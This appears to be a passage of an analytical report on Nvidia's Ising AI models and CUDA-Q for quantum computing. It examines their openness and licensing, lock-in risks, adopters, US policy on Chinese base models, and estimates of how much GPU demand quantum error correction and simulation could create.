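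Kevin Kissell, a senior architect at the French quantum computing company Alice & Bob, has proposed a design in which AI has this kind of role. Quantum Computing Report's *Alice & Bob Proposes Decoupled AI Topologies* describes the design. The control hardware makes two copies of the measurement signals, which is possible because they are ordinary data, not quantum states. One copy goes to an FPGA or custom chip that sits beside the readout equipment and has to respond within a microsecond. The other goes through NVQLink to GPUs, where AI models check for drift over longer periods and send improved settings back to the chip.

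In this design, AI sets the policy and simpler hardware carries it out. Operating system designers make the same distinction, and it fits "control plane", the other half of Huang's phrase, even better.

But Ising Calibration would be an awkward fit for this role because it interprets plots from separate calibration experiments, while Kissell's design learns from a continuous stream of measurements. The network that Nvidia's researchers built to estimate noise from syndromes is a closer match. Kissell's design is also still a proposal that Alice & Bob is exploring.

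### Who decides what runs?

The main objection is that an operating system has to control what happens next, and Ising doesn't. It provides two services, reading plots and removing easy errors, but another program has to call them, supply the data and control how the results are used.

Recent designs for quantum control systems make this division explicit. *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) divides the software for error-corrected programs into five modules. Three plan the program, choose its resources and translate it into physical instructions. The fourth, the decoder, sends corrections to the fifth, a controller that combines them with the instructions and selects what to dispatch. An Ising pre-decoder would be only part of the decoder module.

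*QCORE* (2026), a design for control hardware, treats calibration and error correction as separate services and keeps both apart from the circuits that run the program. When the calibration service produces a new setting, the system checks that it matches the current configuration and waits for a safe moment to apply it, so that a background update doesn't change a pulse in the middle of a computation. This safeguard would be especially useful with a model like Ising Calibration, which sometimes classifies a failed experiment as a success.

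In December, Nvidia proposed a similar division of labour between GPUs, LPUs and CPUs. Ising Calibration could do part of the GPU's work, but the CPU would orchestrate the flow of the program, which is the job closest to an operating system's. All three chips would connect to a separate control system for the quantum processor.

A quantum computer needs a compiler and a controller, but it can run without Ising, as Google's and Quantinuum's have done. If any Nvidia product is comparable to an operating system, it is CUDA-Q, though it still needs another company's electronics to control the qubits.

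## Can open models and software make Nvidia's platform the standard?

Nvidia doesn't charge for CUDA-Q or the Ising models and earns its money from hardware. The free software benefits Nvidia if it leads quantum companies and laboratories to buy Nvidia's GPUs instead of a competitor's. But the more open the software is, the more easily its users can switch to another company's chips, so Nvidia's gain depends on which parts it has opened.

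### Licences, code and data

In April, Nvidia called Ising a family of "open source quantum AI models". For an AI model, "open source" suggests that outsiders can get the training code and data as well as the weights, which are the numbers the model learned. "Open weight" promises only the weights, and Cao and colleagues use this narrower term for Ising Calibration. The licences vary across the family:

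| Release | Licence |
|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 (weights) | Nvidia Open Model License |
| Ising Calibration 1 (packaged container) | Nvidia Software License Agreement |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 (weights) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Surface-code decoders (weights) | Nvidia Open Model License |
| Colour-code decoder (weights) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Decoder training code | Apache 2.0 |
| CUDA-Q (source code) | Apache 2.0 |

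Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the code. OpenMDW is a similarly permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, designed to cover a model's weights, code and data together. Nvidia wrote the Open Model License itself. Commercial use is allowed, according to Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast* (2026), the documentation for the faster surface-code decoder. Both models released in July use OpenMDW, so Nvidia seems to be moving away from its own licence.

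The container bundles the first Calibration model with the software that serves it, ready to run. Nvidia puts the container under a proprietary licence, but a lab can instead download the weights and run them with other software.

Users have to log in to Hugging Face, the site that hosts the decoders, to download the weights. For the colour-code model, they also have to share their contact details, according to Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast* (2026). This is a minor requirement for users and could give Nvidia a useful list of potential GPU customers. Quantum Computing Report's *NVIDIA Launches Open Ising Decoder Architecture* (2026) says these weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the model's own documentation lists OpenMDW.

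The decoders are the most open part of Ising, because a lab can train one from scratch. Nvidia's public code repository, *Ising Decoding*, includes the software that generates the simulated errors for training. Nvidia recommends at least 100 passes of 67 million examples each, or about 6.7 billion in total, on eight GPUs. The lab describes its processor's noise with 25 error probabilities. Noisier examples are better for training, so if these probabilities are low, the software multiplies them all by the same factor to make the most error-prone kind of operation fail 0.6 percent of the time.

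Ising Calibration is less open than the decoders, although Nvidia called the whole family "fully open" in its April post. Nvidia provides recipes for training the finished model further, so a lab can adapt it to its own plots. But according to Nvidia's documentation, the 72,500 questions and answers used to train version 1.5 came from an internal generator, and the only dataset on Nvidia's main Ising page is the QCalEval benchmark. A lab would therefore struggle to repeat the original training.

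CUDA-Q's source code is public, and Stanciuc says CUDA-Q Logical, the newer software for planning logical qubits, is also open source. However, CUDA-Q's fastest simulators use cuQuantum, whose core libraries are proprietary and run only on Nvidia's GPUs.

Public code and weights also let outsiders check Nvidia's claims. In its post on the colour-code decoder, Nvidia reports 347.7 times fewer logical errors than Chromobius at distance 31 and a physical error rate of 0.3 percent. The model's documentation gives a best result of about 356 times fewer, at 0.2 percent. The heading on the post's sample code gives an error rate of 0.3 percent, but the code sets it to 0.1 percent. Anyone with enough computing time can run the model at all three rates. For surface codes, a lab can also load syndromes recorded on its own processor and compare Ising's results with those from PyMatching alone.

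### What needs an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia's decoder training software needs an Nvidia GPU because it gets its simulated examples from cuStabilizer, which is part of cuQuantum. A lab with AMD GPUs would have to replace that part of the software.

Running a trained decoder is less restrictive. The networks use PyTorch, an open-source AI framework, and users can export them to ONNX, a file format that many companies' chips support. In its documentation for the surface-code decoder, Nvidia lists only its own GPUs as compatible hardware and says an ordinary CPU will work but is too slow for production use.

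A network with four or six layers shouldn't be hard to move to another chip, but a lab that moved one could no longer rely on Nvidia's published speeds. Nvidia timed the Accurate pipeline at 2.33 microseconds per round on a GB300, using 16-bit numbers. It also used a GB300 for its colour-code timings, but with FP8, an 8-bit number format that recent GPUs process especially quickly. Nvidia's real-time decoding example uses TensorRT, its tool for making trained networks run faster on its GPUs. TensorRT is optional, but a lab that didn't use it would have to optimise the network some other way.

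Ising Calibration would probably be easier to move to other companies' chips. Both versions have the same basic design as the general-purpose models Nvidia started from, and both run on vLLM, an open-source program that also supports AMD's GPUs. Nvidia tested the first version on two L40S cards, which are far cheaper than a GB300 system. A slower chip would also matter less, since a calibration agent can wait a few seconds for an answer.

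Users therefore depend most on Nvidia's hardware for training decoders and for decoding in real time, where the software is hardest to replace without losing speed.

### How CUDA sold GPUs

Nvidia has profited from free software before. In 2007 it released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs for scientific work as well as graphics. CUDA was free but proprietary, and it worked only on Nvidia's chips. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used it to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming GPUs. AlexNet's success helped start the deep learning boom, and developers of AI frameworks then built on Nvidia's libraries. Anyone who wanted to use a different chip first had to get all this software working on it.

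The cost of switching can protect Nvidia even when a rival is cheaper. Suppose that moving a decoder to another company's GPUs would cost a lab $250,000 in engineers' time, and that the rival hardware would save $50,000 per quantum computer. A lab with one machine should stay with Nvidia. A manufacturer that plans to build ten machines would save $500,000 on hardware, so it should switch. Lock-in is therefore stronger for small research groups than for the companies that might one day buy the most GPUs.

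24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's CUDA-Q Logical Layer Is Staking a Quantum Claim* argues that Nvidia is repeating its CUDA strategy. On this view, developers who start with CUDA-Q now will find it more expensive each year to switch, whichever kind of qubit wins. The argument is somewhat persuasive because Nvidia is offering its tools before most companies have an error-corrected machine to run.

But CUDA programs Nvidia's own chips, which do the main computation. In a quantum computer, another company makes the main chip. That company usually has a compiler and control software already, and can decide how much of the machine CUDA-Q may use. Nvidia also entered this market late. IBM released programming tools in 2017, five years before Nvidia announced the platform that became CUDA-Q.

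The licences also differ. CUDA-Q's licence would let a competitor copy the source code and adapt it to its own GPUs, but the competitor would still need a substitute for cuQuantum.

Ising's decoders also depend on free software that other people wrote. PyMatching or Chromobius has to finish every correction, and Nvidia uses Stim, an open-source simulator from Google, to produce test data. A lab that drops Ising can keep using all three. It would lose some speed and accuracy on noisy hardware, but its decoder would still work.

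### Who uses Ising?

Nvidia's April announcement named 12 organisations that were already using Ising Calibration:

- companies: Atom Computing, Conductor Quantum, EeroQ, Infleqtion, IonQ, IQM and Q-CTRL;
- research institutions: Academia Sinica, Fermilab, Harvard, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

Another 12 were deploying Ising Decoding:

- companies: EdenCode, Infleqtion, IQM, Quantum Elements and SEEQC;
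- research institutions: Cornell, Sandia National Laboratories, Yonsei University, the University of Chicago, the University of Southern California, and the University of California's San Diego and Santa Barbara campuses.

Infleqtion and IQM are on both lists, so Nvidia named 22 organisations in total. That is a good share of a small industry, but the lists are weak evidence of adoption. Nvidia chose the names, and "in use" could mean anything from one researcher's trial to a system that calibrates a machine every night. The lists also leave out Google, IBM and Quantinuum, which have some of the strongest error-correction teams.

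Co-authoring the QCalEval paper is better evidence of commitment than agreeing to appear in a press release, because it takes more effort. Eight of the 12 Calibration users have researchers among its authors. The other four are Academia Sinica, Atom Computing, IonQ and Q-CTRL. Co-authorship doesn't show that a lab relies on the model, though, and it makes the lab a less independent judge of the result.

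Published measurements are more useful. The University of California San Diego and EdenCode both reported how much the decoders helped in simulations. EdenCode's results are partly launch publicity, since Quantum Computing Report covered them the day after the launch. Atom Computing's reported 15-fold improvement in calibration is too vague to add much.

There are also signs of use beyond the original lists. Conductor Quantum, a start-up that makes software for quantum hardware, was only on the Calibration list, but its product documentation now also describes the decoders, in *NVIDIA Ising Decoding*. Gao and colleagues released their competing decoder, QuantiSpect, as a set of changes to Nvidia's repository, using Nvidia's code as a convenient common framework for training and testing.

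Download figures can't yet show whether Nvidia's platform is becoming the standard. Hugging Face counted 52 downloads of Calibration 1.5 and four of the colour-code decoder, but both counts were taken within days of release and exclude copies downloaded from Nvidia's own catalogue. Even a very successful model for calibrating quantum processors would have few downloads, because few people have a quantum processor.

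CUDA-Q Logical has a similar group of early users. Stanciuc and 24/7 Wall St. together name Fermilab, Sandia, IonQ, Infleqtion, IQM and Diraq. All except Diraq were on the Ising lists in April. Nvidia has persuaded its existing partners to try several of its products, which is easier than winning over companies that have products of their own.

### IBM buys from both sides

IBM is a better test of whether Nvidia can set a standard, because IBM makes its own processors and has its own software and decoders. On 16 November, IBM (2026) announced a research platform with Nvidia and Fermilab that would put Nvidia's DGX B200 systems, each with eight GPUs, beside IBM's quantum computers. The quantum computers include machines with the 120-qubit Nighthawk processor, which can run circuits of up to 7,500 two-qubit operations.

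The partners want to study how several quantum processors could work together on one problem, and how to expand the conventional computers beside them. They also plan to work on calculations in nuclear and high-energy physics. IBM says the three organisations "intend to launch" the platform, so the plan isn't yet evidence of a working system. IBM also says that its earlier scientific simulations with Nvidia and the Japanese research institute RIKEN were 79 times more accurate than previous work.

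The companies describe Nvidia's role a little differently. Nvidia says the collaboration combines its "accelerated computing and software" with IBM's quantum computers. IBM's description focuses on hardware, with Nvidia's systems placed next to its own. IBM can use those systems and keep Qiskit, its own software for programming quantum computers. In that case, Nvidia would still sell GPUs but wouldn't control how IBM's customers write their programs.

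IBM also isn't relying on Nvidia for GPUs. Rojas reports that earlier in November, IBM launched a similar platform for error correction with AMD and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The first installation is to put a Nighthawk processor beside Umbra, an Oak Ridge computer with AMD's Instinct MI355X GPUs and EPYC CPUs. IBM will then be able to compare the two suppliers on the same kind of quantum chip. If it writes its error-correction software to run on both, it can buy from whichever offers the better price or speed.

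The two IBM projects are strong evidence that Nvidia's platform can still be avoided. They are also decent evidence that a large quantum company wants GPUs near its processors, which helps Nvidia even if AMD gets part of the business.

### Open languages and interfaces

Several open standards make it easier to move a quantum program between systems. Each covers a different part of the job:

| Standard | Origin | Use |
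|---|---|---|
| Qiskit | IBM, 2017 | Writing programs and preparing them for a processor |
| OpenQASM | IBM, 2017 | Describing a quantum circuit as text |
| QIR | Microsoft, 2020 | Passing a program between compilers and machines |
| QRMI | IBM, Nvidia, Pasqal and open-source developers | Giving supercomputers a common way to use quantum processors |

Qiskit competes directly with CUDA-Q as a programming tool. CUDA-Q can use both the OpenQASM and QIR formats. A company that already accepts one of these formats can support CUDA-Q with little extra work, but the same format lets its customers use other programming tools.

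The Quantum Resource Management Interface (QRMI) connects to Slurm, the supercomputer scheduler. According to IBM, Slurm previously had no built-in way to represent a quantum processor. A GPU belongs to one computer in the cluster, while many computers may share a quantum processor, so the usual way of assigning GPUs doesn't suit quantum processors. With QRMI and a newer Slurm feature for shared equipment, a supercomputing centre can reserve time on a quantum processor and limit its use, as it does with CPUs and GPUs.

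Nvidia helped IBM and Pasqal, a French maker of neutral-atom computers, build an interface that works with any vendor. Nvidia owns Slurm's main developer, so it could instead have favoured a system that worked best with its own products. It benefits from the vendor-neutral interface because supercomputing centres that add quantum processors may also need more GPUs.

Lock-in is most plausible in live error correction. OpenQASM can describe a circuit and call an outside function, but it doesn't supply the function. If that function is a decoder tuned for an Nvidia GPU and an NVQLink connection, a lab that changes chips has to rewrite the decoder and check that every answer still arrives in time. A company with a working error-corrected machine would be reluctant to take that risk for a small saving.

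Few companies have reached that stage, however, and those closest to it have alternatives. Google and IBM have their own decoders, Riverlane sells one for FPGAs, and AMD and Xanadu have their own fast link. NVQLink's design is also open enough for other companies to build their own versions, so Nvidia can't easily use the link to keep competitors out.

CUDA-Q could well become a standard, especially for companies too small to write their own compiler and for supercomputing centres with several kinds of quantum processor. It is much less likely to become the only practical choice the way CUDA nearly did in AI, so Nvidia would still have to win GPU orders on speed and price.

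### Ising's Chinese base model

New rules on Chinese AI could limit the use of the first Ising Calibration model in American government work, because Nvidia built it on Alibaba's Qwen. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's 12 recommendations include barring models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

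If Congress followed the chairs' reasoning, the recommendation would probably cover a model that an American company has fine-tuned. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" and still carry its original training. Ising Calibration 1 nearly fits that description, except that Nvidia openly names the base model. The report's examples also support this reading of the recommendation, since they include a version of Qwen that Airbnb had fine-tuned and was running on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

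A ban on federal contract work could also cover the national laboratories, since the Department of Energy pays outside organisations to run Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Nvidia listed both as Calibration users. Quantum companies with government contracts could face the same restriction. The ban wouldn't affect Sandia's use of the decoders, because Sandia is only on the Decoding list and Nvidia trained those models from scratch.

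This is only a recommendation for now, and its effect on Ising would depend on how a law defined a Chinese model. Ising would be covered if the definition included derivatives, but not if it considered only the company supplying the product. The government has already placed a narrower restriction on DeepSeek, a different Chinese company from the one that develops Qwen. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

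A broad rule on derivatives would be hard to enforce. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March. The House chairs' proposals include an AI bill of materials, which would list the components of an AI product and make these derivatives easier to find.

Nvidia already has a replacement, the Gemma-based Calibration 1.5, which it released four months before the House report. The sample code on Nvidia's web page for the first model now calls version 1.5, and both versions accept requests in the same standard format. A laboratory could therefore switch fairly easily, though it would need more computing power and would have to check the new model's answers on its own plots.

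Version 1.5 still has a link to Qwen, because Nvidia used a larger Qwen model to expand some of the text in the training data. A ban on Chinese models and their derivatives probably wouldn't cover version 1.5, since it contains none of Qwen's weights, but a rule that also covered training data would.

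## What would quantum computing add to demand for GPUs?

Quantum computing could affect Nvidia's GPU sales in four ways. Companies could buy GPUs to calibrate quantum processors and decode their errors. Researchers could buy them to simulate quantum hardware and train decoders. Supercomputing centres could buy them for scientific programs that use both GPUs and quantum processors. Quantum processors could also take over work that GPUs do now, which would reduce sales.

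### Analysts and investors after the launch

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, connected the Ising launch to Nvidia's other products. "Naturally, these advances run on the Nvidia platform," he said in *Nvidia launches open models for AI-based quantum computing* (2026). He expected companies to link quantum computers with AI systems and supercomputers, partly on their own premises and partly in the cloud, but he didn't estimate how many GPUs this would take. His firm sells technology research and advice, so it benefits when executives think a new technology needs their attention.

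Investors reacted more strongly. Shares in IonQ and D-Wave rose 50 percent in the week of the launch on 14 April 2026, according to Quartz's *Nvidia's open-source Ising models aim to accelerate quantum error correction and calibration* (2026). Rigetti and Quantum Computing Inc. gained more than 20 percent. Even after the rise, D-Wave was down about 20 percent since January and Rigetti about 15 percent. D-Wave must therefore have lost nearly half its value between January and that week, so its gain was partly a recovery.

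The rise is weak evidence about GPU sales because these companies make quantum processors. Investors may have thought Ising would make the processors useful sooner or cheaper to run, and neither would require many GPUs. These shares also move sharply on very little news, as IonQ's did after Huang's forecast in January 2025.

A higher share price can help a company raise money for equipment, but the quantum companies that might buy GPUs are small. Constellation Research reports that Infleqtion expected about $40 million in revenue for 2026. Even if it spent all of that on GPUs, Nvidia's revenue would barely change.

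### An $11 billion market

Nvidia cites a forecast by the analyst firm Resonance that the quantum computing market will exceed $11 billion in 2030. Resonance sells market data on the quantum industry and publishes The Quantum Insider, so it stands to gain from the industry's growth. Quartz notes that the forecast depends on further progress in error correction and building larger machines.

For Nvidia, $11 billion is a small amount. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion the quarter before. At the latest rate, it brings in $11 billion in about nine days and would bring in roughly $463 billion in a year.

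The forecast also covers the whole quantum market, including quantum processors, which Nvidia doesn't make. If a tenth of the spending went to Nvidia, it would receive $1.1 billion, or about 0.2 percent of its current annual rate.

Nvidia's revenue breakdown doesn't show how much it earns from quantum computing now. Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of revenue in the October quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A summary of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides the total into three categories:

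| Category | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale (the largest cloud companies) | $60.1 billion |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $47.5 billion |
| Edge computing | $8.2 billion |

These add up to the full $115.8 billion, so they include any quantum sales. Those sales would be hard to separate anyway, because a laboratory can use the same GPU for decoding and then for climate modelling.

### How many decoders does a logical qubit need?

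Decoding is the easiest source of demand to estimate, because Chamberland and colleagues give a formula for the number of decoders that must run in parallel. If one decoder is slower than the quantum processor, enough copies can keep up by processing different stretches of the syndrome data.

Each copy receives a window of rounds. In the middle is the commit region, where the decoder's corrections are final. A buffer on each side lets the decoder see error chains that cross the region's edges. The decoders first process many commit regions at once, each with its buffers, and then make a second pass over the gaps between them. To avoid a growing backlog, the number of parallel decoders has to satisfy

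*N*_par ≥ 2 × *T*_DEC / [(*T*_l + *T*_s) × (*n*_com + *n*_W)].

*T*_DEC is the time to decode one block, *T*_s is the time to measure one round, and *T*_l is the time to send the results to the decoder. The commit region has *n*_com rounds, and each buffer has *n*_W rounds. The 2 accounts for the two passes.

For a surface-code patch of distance 13 with a physical error rate of 0.006, PyMatching alone takes 9.97 microseconds per round, or about 130 microseconds for a 13-round block. The researchers don't give their value for *T*_l + *T*_s, but 1.25 microseconds reproduces their answers. If the commit region and each buffer are also 13 rounds long, the formula gives 2 × 130 / (1.25 × 26) = 8, so one logical qubit needs eight copies of PyMatching.

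With these window sizes, the formula reduces to the time to decode a round divided by the time to measure and send it. The pre-decoder is a faster version of Model 1, the researchers' smallest network. It takes about 2.3 microseconds per round on a GPU, and PyMatching then takes about 3.05 microseconds on a CPU, for a total of 5.35. Dividing that by the 1.25 microseconds it takes to measure and send a round gives 4.3, which rounds up to five decoders, each consisting of a GPU and a CPU.

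A GPU can also process blocks from several logical qubits together, which is called batching. Two blocks take no longer than one, so five GPUs can serve two logical qubits. With 64 blocks at a time, the researchers report a 12.5-fold reduction in parallel resources, which corresponds to 41 GPUs for 64 logical qubits (8 × 64 / 41 ≈ 12.5).

The next table extends these figures to 100 and 1,000 logical qubits. PyMatching normally decodes a block on one CPU core, so the table shows the number of cores. In the rows with a pre-decoder, the GPUs are assumed to share a pool of cores.

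| Set-up | GPUs for 100 qubits | GPUs for 1,000 qubits | CPU cores for 100 qubits | CPU cores for 1,000 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyMatching alone | 0 | 0 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Pre-decoder, one block per GPU | 500 | 5,000 | 244 | 2,440 |
| Pre-decoder, two blocks per GPU | 250 | 2,500 | 244 | 2,440 |
| Pre-decoder, 64 blocks per GPU | 64 | 640 | 244 | 2,440 |

Batching reduces the number of GPUs needed, but not CPU cores, because PyMatching must still finish every block separately. The GPU counts assume that each GPU waits for PyMatching to finish before starting another block. If each GPU started the next block immediately, the one-block set-up would need only about 184 GPUs for 100 qubits and 1,840 for 1,000.

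The 12.5-fold saving is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares GPUs with the eight copies of PyMatching, which run on CPUs. An Nvidia Grace CPU has 72 cores, so about 111 of these CPUs could provide the 8,000 cores that PyMatching needs for 1,000 qubits when it runs alone. They would probably cost much less than 640 GPUs.

A buyer would therefore need another reason to add GPUs. For a distance-13 patch that only stores a qubit, that reason is speed when each GPU handles one or two blocks, because the answer arrives in about half the time PyMatching takes alone. The largest batch, 64 blocks, loses that advantage because it takes about 650 microseconds, roughly five times as long as PyMatching alone. The faster version of Model 1 also makes only about 1 percent fewer logical errors than PyMatching at this distance.

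### When the estimate would change

The estimate could be too low because it uses 13-round blocks. Elsewhere in the paper, Chamberland and colleagues decode blocks three times as long, to include the buffers on both sides of the commit region. Using these longer blocks could raise the counts in the table by up to a factor of three.

Larger patches would mostly add to demand for CPU cores. At distance 31 and the same error rate, PyMatching alone would need about 73 cores for each logical qubit, or roughly one Grace CPU. Adding the pre-decoder would reduce that to about 24 cores and require fewer than two GPUs, if each GPU starts its next block immediately. The GPU count hardly changes with patch size because a GPU takes only slightly longer per round to process a large block than a small one.

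Better qubits would weaken the case for GPUs. A physical error rate of 0.006 is so close to the surface code's threshold that a distance-13 patch would have a logical error rate of about 2 percent, according to the researchers' formula. A thousand such logical qubits would be useless for most programs. At a physical error rate of 0.003, PyMatching alone needs only three cores per logical qubit and is faster than the pipeline with the pre-decoder. The machines most likely to run useful programs may therefore have the least need for this pre-decoder.

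Machines with slower qubits would need even fewer GPUs. If a neutral-atom machine takes a millisecond per round, one GPU could run the pre-decoder for more than 400 logical qubits. Some atom and ion machines will use codes that are harder to decode, so they could need more GPUs than this.

Logical gates, however, could increase demand. Lattice surgery can create merged patches with an effective distance well over 100, which the decoders have to divide into blocks in space as well as time. Chamberland and colleagues say this "may require hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, which is why they think batching is worth the delay. They give no calculation for this rough figure, but it is at least 40 times the largest GPU count in the table, so it affects the estimate more than any other assumption.

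### What the decoders would be worth to Nvidia

If each GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the surrounding computer, the GPUs for a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would cost $250 million with one block per GPU, or $32 million with batches of 64. This would be a very large order for a quantum company, but Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, give or take 3 percent. The GPUs for 15 such machines, even at the higher price, would cost less than that 3 percent.

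Nobody has built one of these machines yet. To add 1 percent to Nvidia's revenue at its latest rate, builders would have to buy GPUs for about 19 of them a year, or about 145 a year with batches of 64.

The figures for lattice surgery would change this conclusion. A single machine with 200,000 GPUs would bring Nvidia $10 billion, or more than 2 percent of its annualized revenue. A 12.5-fold saving would cut that to $800 million. But a company facing a $10 billion decoding bill would have a strong reason to design its own chip.

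Nvidia's LPUs are another possible substitute for GPUs. If LPUs did the decoding, as Nvidia proposes, the company would still make a sale, but that sale wouldn't add to demand for GPUs.

Calibration needs much less hardware than decoding does on a fast machine. One GPU can run the compressed version of Ising Calibration 1.5, though a large processor might need several copies to check many qubits at once. Even with ten GPUs each, 1,000 quantum computers would need only 10,000 GPUs, worth $500 million at the same assumed price.

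### Simulation and training

Researchers already use GPUs to simulate quantum processors, so demand for GPUs for simulation doesn't depend on when useful quantum computers arrive. In principle, it could grow enormously. The 576 GPUs planned for Nvidia's Boston centre could hold the full simulated state of about 42 qubits in memory, while 50 qubits would take nearly 100,000 of the same GPUs.

At the assumed price, those GPUs would cost about $5 billion, so few customers would buy them just to add eight qubits. For some larger circuits, researchers can use approximate simulations or a real quantum processor. Exact simulation is therefore likely to remain a steady use for GPUs that laboratories share with other projects.

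Training decoders also takes few GPUs by the standards of AI. Chamberland and colleagues trained their five smaller networks on eight GPUs each. Their sixth used 32 GPUs and four times as many passes through the data. The network that estimates noise also trained on 32 GPUs. If 100 laboratories each bought 32 GPUs for this work, they would spend $160 million in total, but many could instead rent GPUs for a few days or use ones they already have.

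A lab may need to retrain its decoder when it changes its processor or error-correction code, but it doesn't need to train a new one for every logical qubit. Training demand therefore grows with the number of designs researchers try, while demand for live decoding grows with the number of logical qubits in use.

Faster software, such as Nvidia's TCBP-JOBS decoder, could reduce the number of GPUs needed for each study. Researchers might then run many more simulations, so total GPU demand could still rise.

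### Scientific programs that use both

Quantum computers could also create demand for GPUs through the conventional calculations that accompany quantum ones. One approach to chemistry uses a quantum processor to find the most important arrangements of a molecule's electrons. A supercomputer then solves the equations for only those arrangements. The second step can be a far larger calculation than the first, so a better quantum processor could create more work for GPUs.

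When Nvidia introduced NVQLink in October 2025, it named chemistry and materials science as uses for systems built with the link. Many supercomputing centres have since adopted it. Nvidia's list includes nine American laboratories and computing centres, among them Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, as well as Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology.

Nearly all of these centres would buy GPUs or similar chips anyway, so a list of NVQLink users doesn't show how many extra GPUs they order because they have a quantum processor. Infleqtion's machine, for example, is to connect to the GB200 NVL72 system already planned for Nvidia's Boston centre, according to Phoenix (凤凰网). Several quantum processors can also share one group of GPUs, especially if researchers use each processor for only part of the day.

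The plan Nvidia announced with IBM and Fermilab is closer to a new source of sales, because it would put Nvidia's systems beside IBM's quantum computers. But IBM has a similar project with AMD, so Nvidia can't count on winning all the business that quantum computers create.

### The US government's 2028 target

Public money could pay for some of the first large orders. On 23 June 2026 the US government announced Quantum Genesis, a programme to build scientifically useful, error-corrected quantum computers by 2028. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World's First Scientifically* (2026) gives a target in the "low hundreds" of logical qubits. An earlier request for information specified 150 to 250, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026).

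With the assumptions in the table and one block per GPU, a machine of that size would need 750 to 1,250 GPUs, which would cost up to $63 million at the assumed price. Batches of 64 would reduce the number of GPUs to roughly 100 to 160.

That is a lot compared with the money on offer. In September the department launched a competition with up to $215 million for American companies that reach set milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). It also announced a testbed for verifying and validating the machines (FedScoop, 2026, *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*). If several companies share the $215 million, GPUs could take up a large part of a winner's award. Competitors would probably seriously consider CPUs, FPGAs or slower qubits that need fewer decoders.

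On 1 December Nvidia linked its error-correction results on Groq chips to the department's quantum targets, presenting the chips, called LPUs, as part of the way to meet them. If a winning team used LPUs for decoding, its largest decoding order from Nvidia might not include GPUs.

The government is also paying for research that could use GPUs. The U.S. Department of Energy has planned $625 million over up to five years for its national quantum research centres, most of which depends on future decisions by Congress. Even if Nvidia received all of this money and all the money from the competition, the total of $840 million would be less than a day of its current revenue.

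It is also unclear what a machine would have to do to count as scientifically useful. In *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, Ivezic (2026), who runs a site about quantum computing and security called PostQuantum.com, points out that the department named eight scientific problems for judging the machines but published no benchmarks for them. His criticism is about the target, not GPU sales, but the target could affect sales. A company could reach 200 logical qubits and still have a machine that few scientists want to use, and there would then be little reason to order more GPUs for copies of it.

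### Could quantum processors replace GPUs?

The Energy Department wants its first quantum computers to work on chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. Supercomputers with GPUs already do a lot of work in these fields, so a successful quantum computer could take over some of it.

However, the U.S. Department of Energy is most interested in problems that conventional computers can't solve, and using a quantum processor for those doesn't take work away from GPUs. The department also says that its planned quantum computing facility will "complement" its existing supercomputers and connect to its AI systems. The department pays for both kinds of machine, so its plan doesn't prove that they will never compete, but it isn't budgeting for quantum computers to replace its GPUs.

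Quantum computers could most plausibly replace GPUs for calculations that GPUs can do only roughly or at great expense, such as modelling molecules whose electrons interact strongly. If a quantum computer did this work better, a laboratory that now uses GPUs for it might buy fewer next time. It might also keep the same number for other simulations, or use the quantum results to train an AI model that makes quick predictions about similar molecules.

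Quantum computing poses little near-term risk to Nvidia's main business. Most of the company's revenue comes from data centres that train and run AI models. This work involves moving huge amounts of ordinary data through billions of parameters. A quantum computer with a few hundred logical qubits can't store those parameters or read the data quickly, and no known quantum method would let it take over the work.
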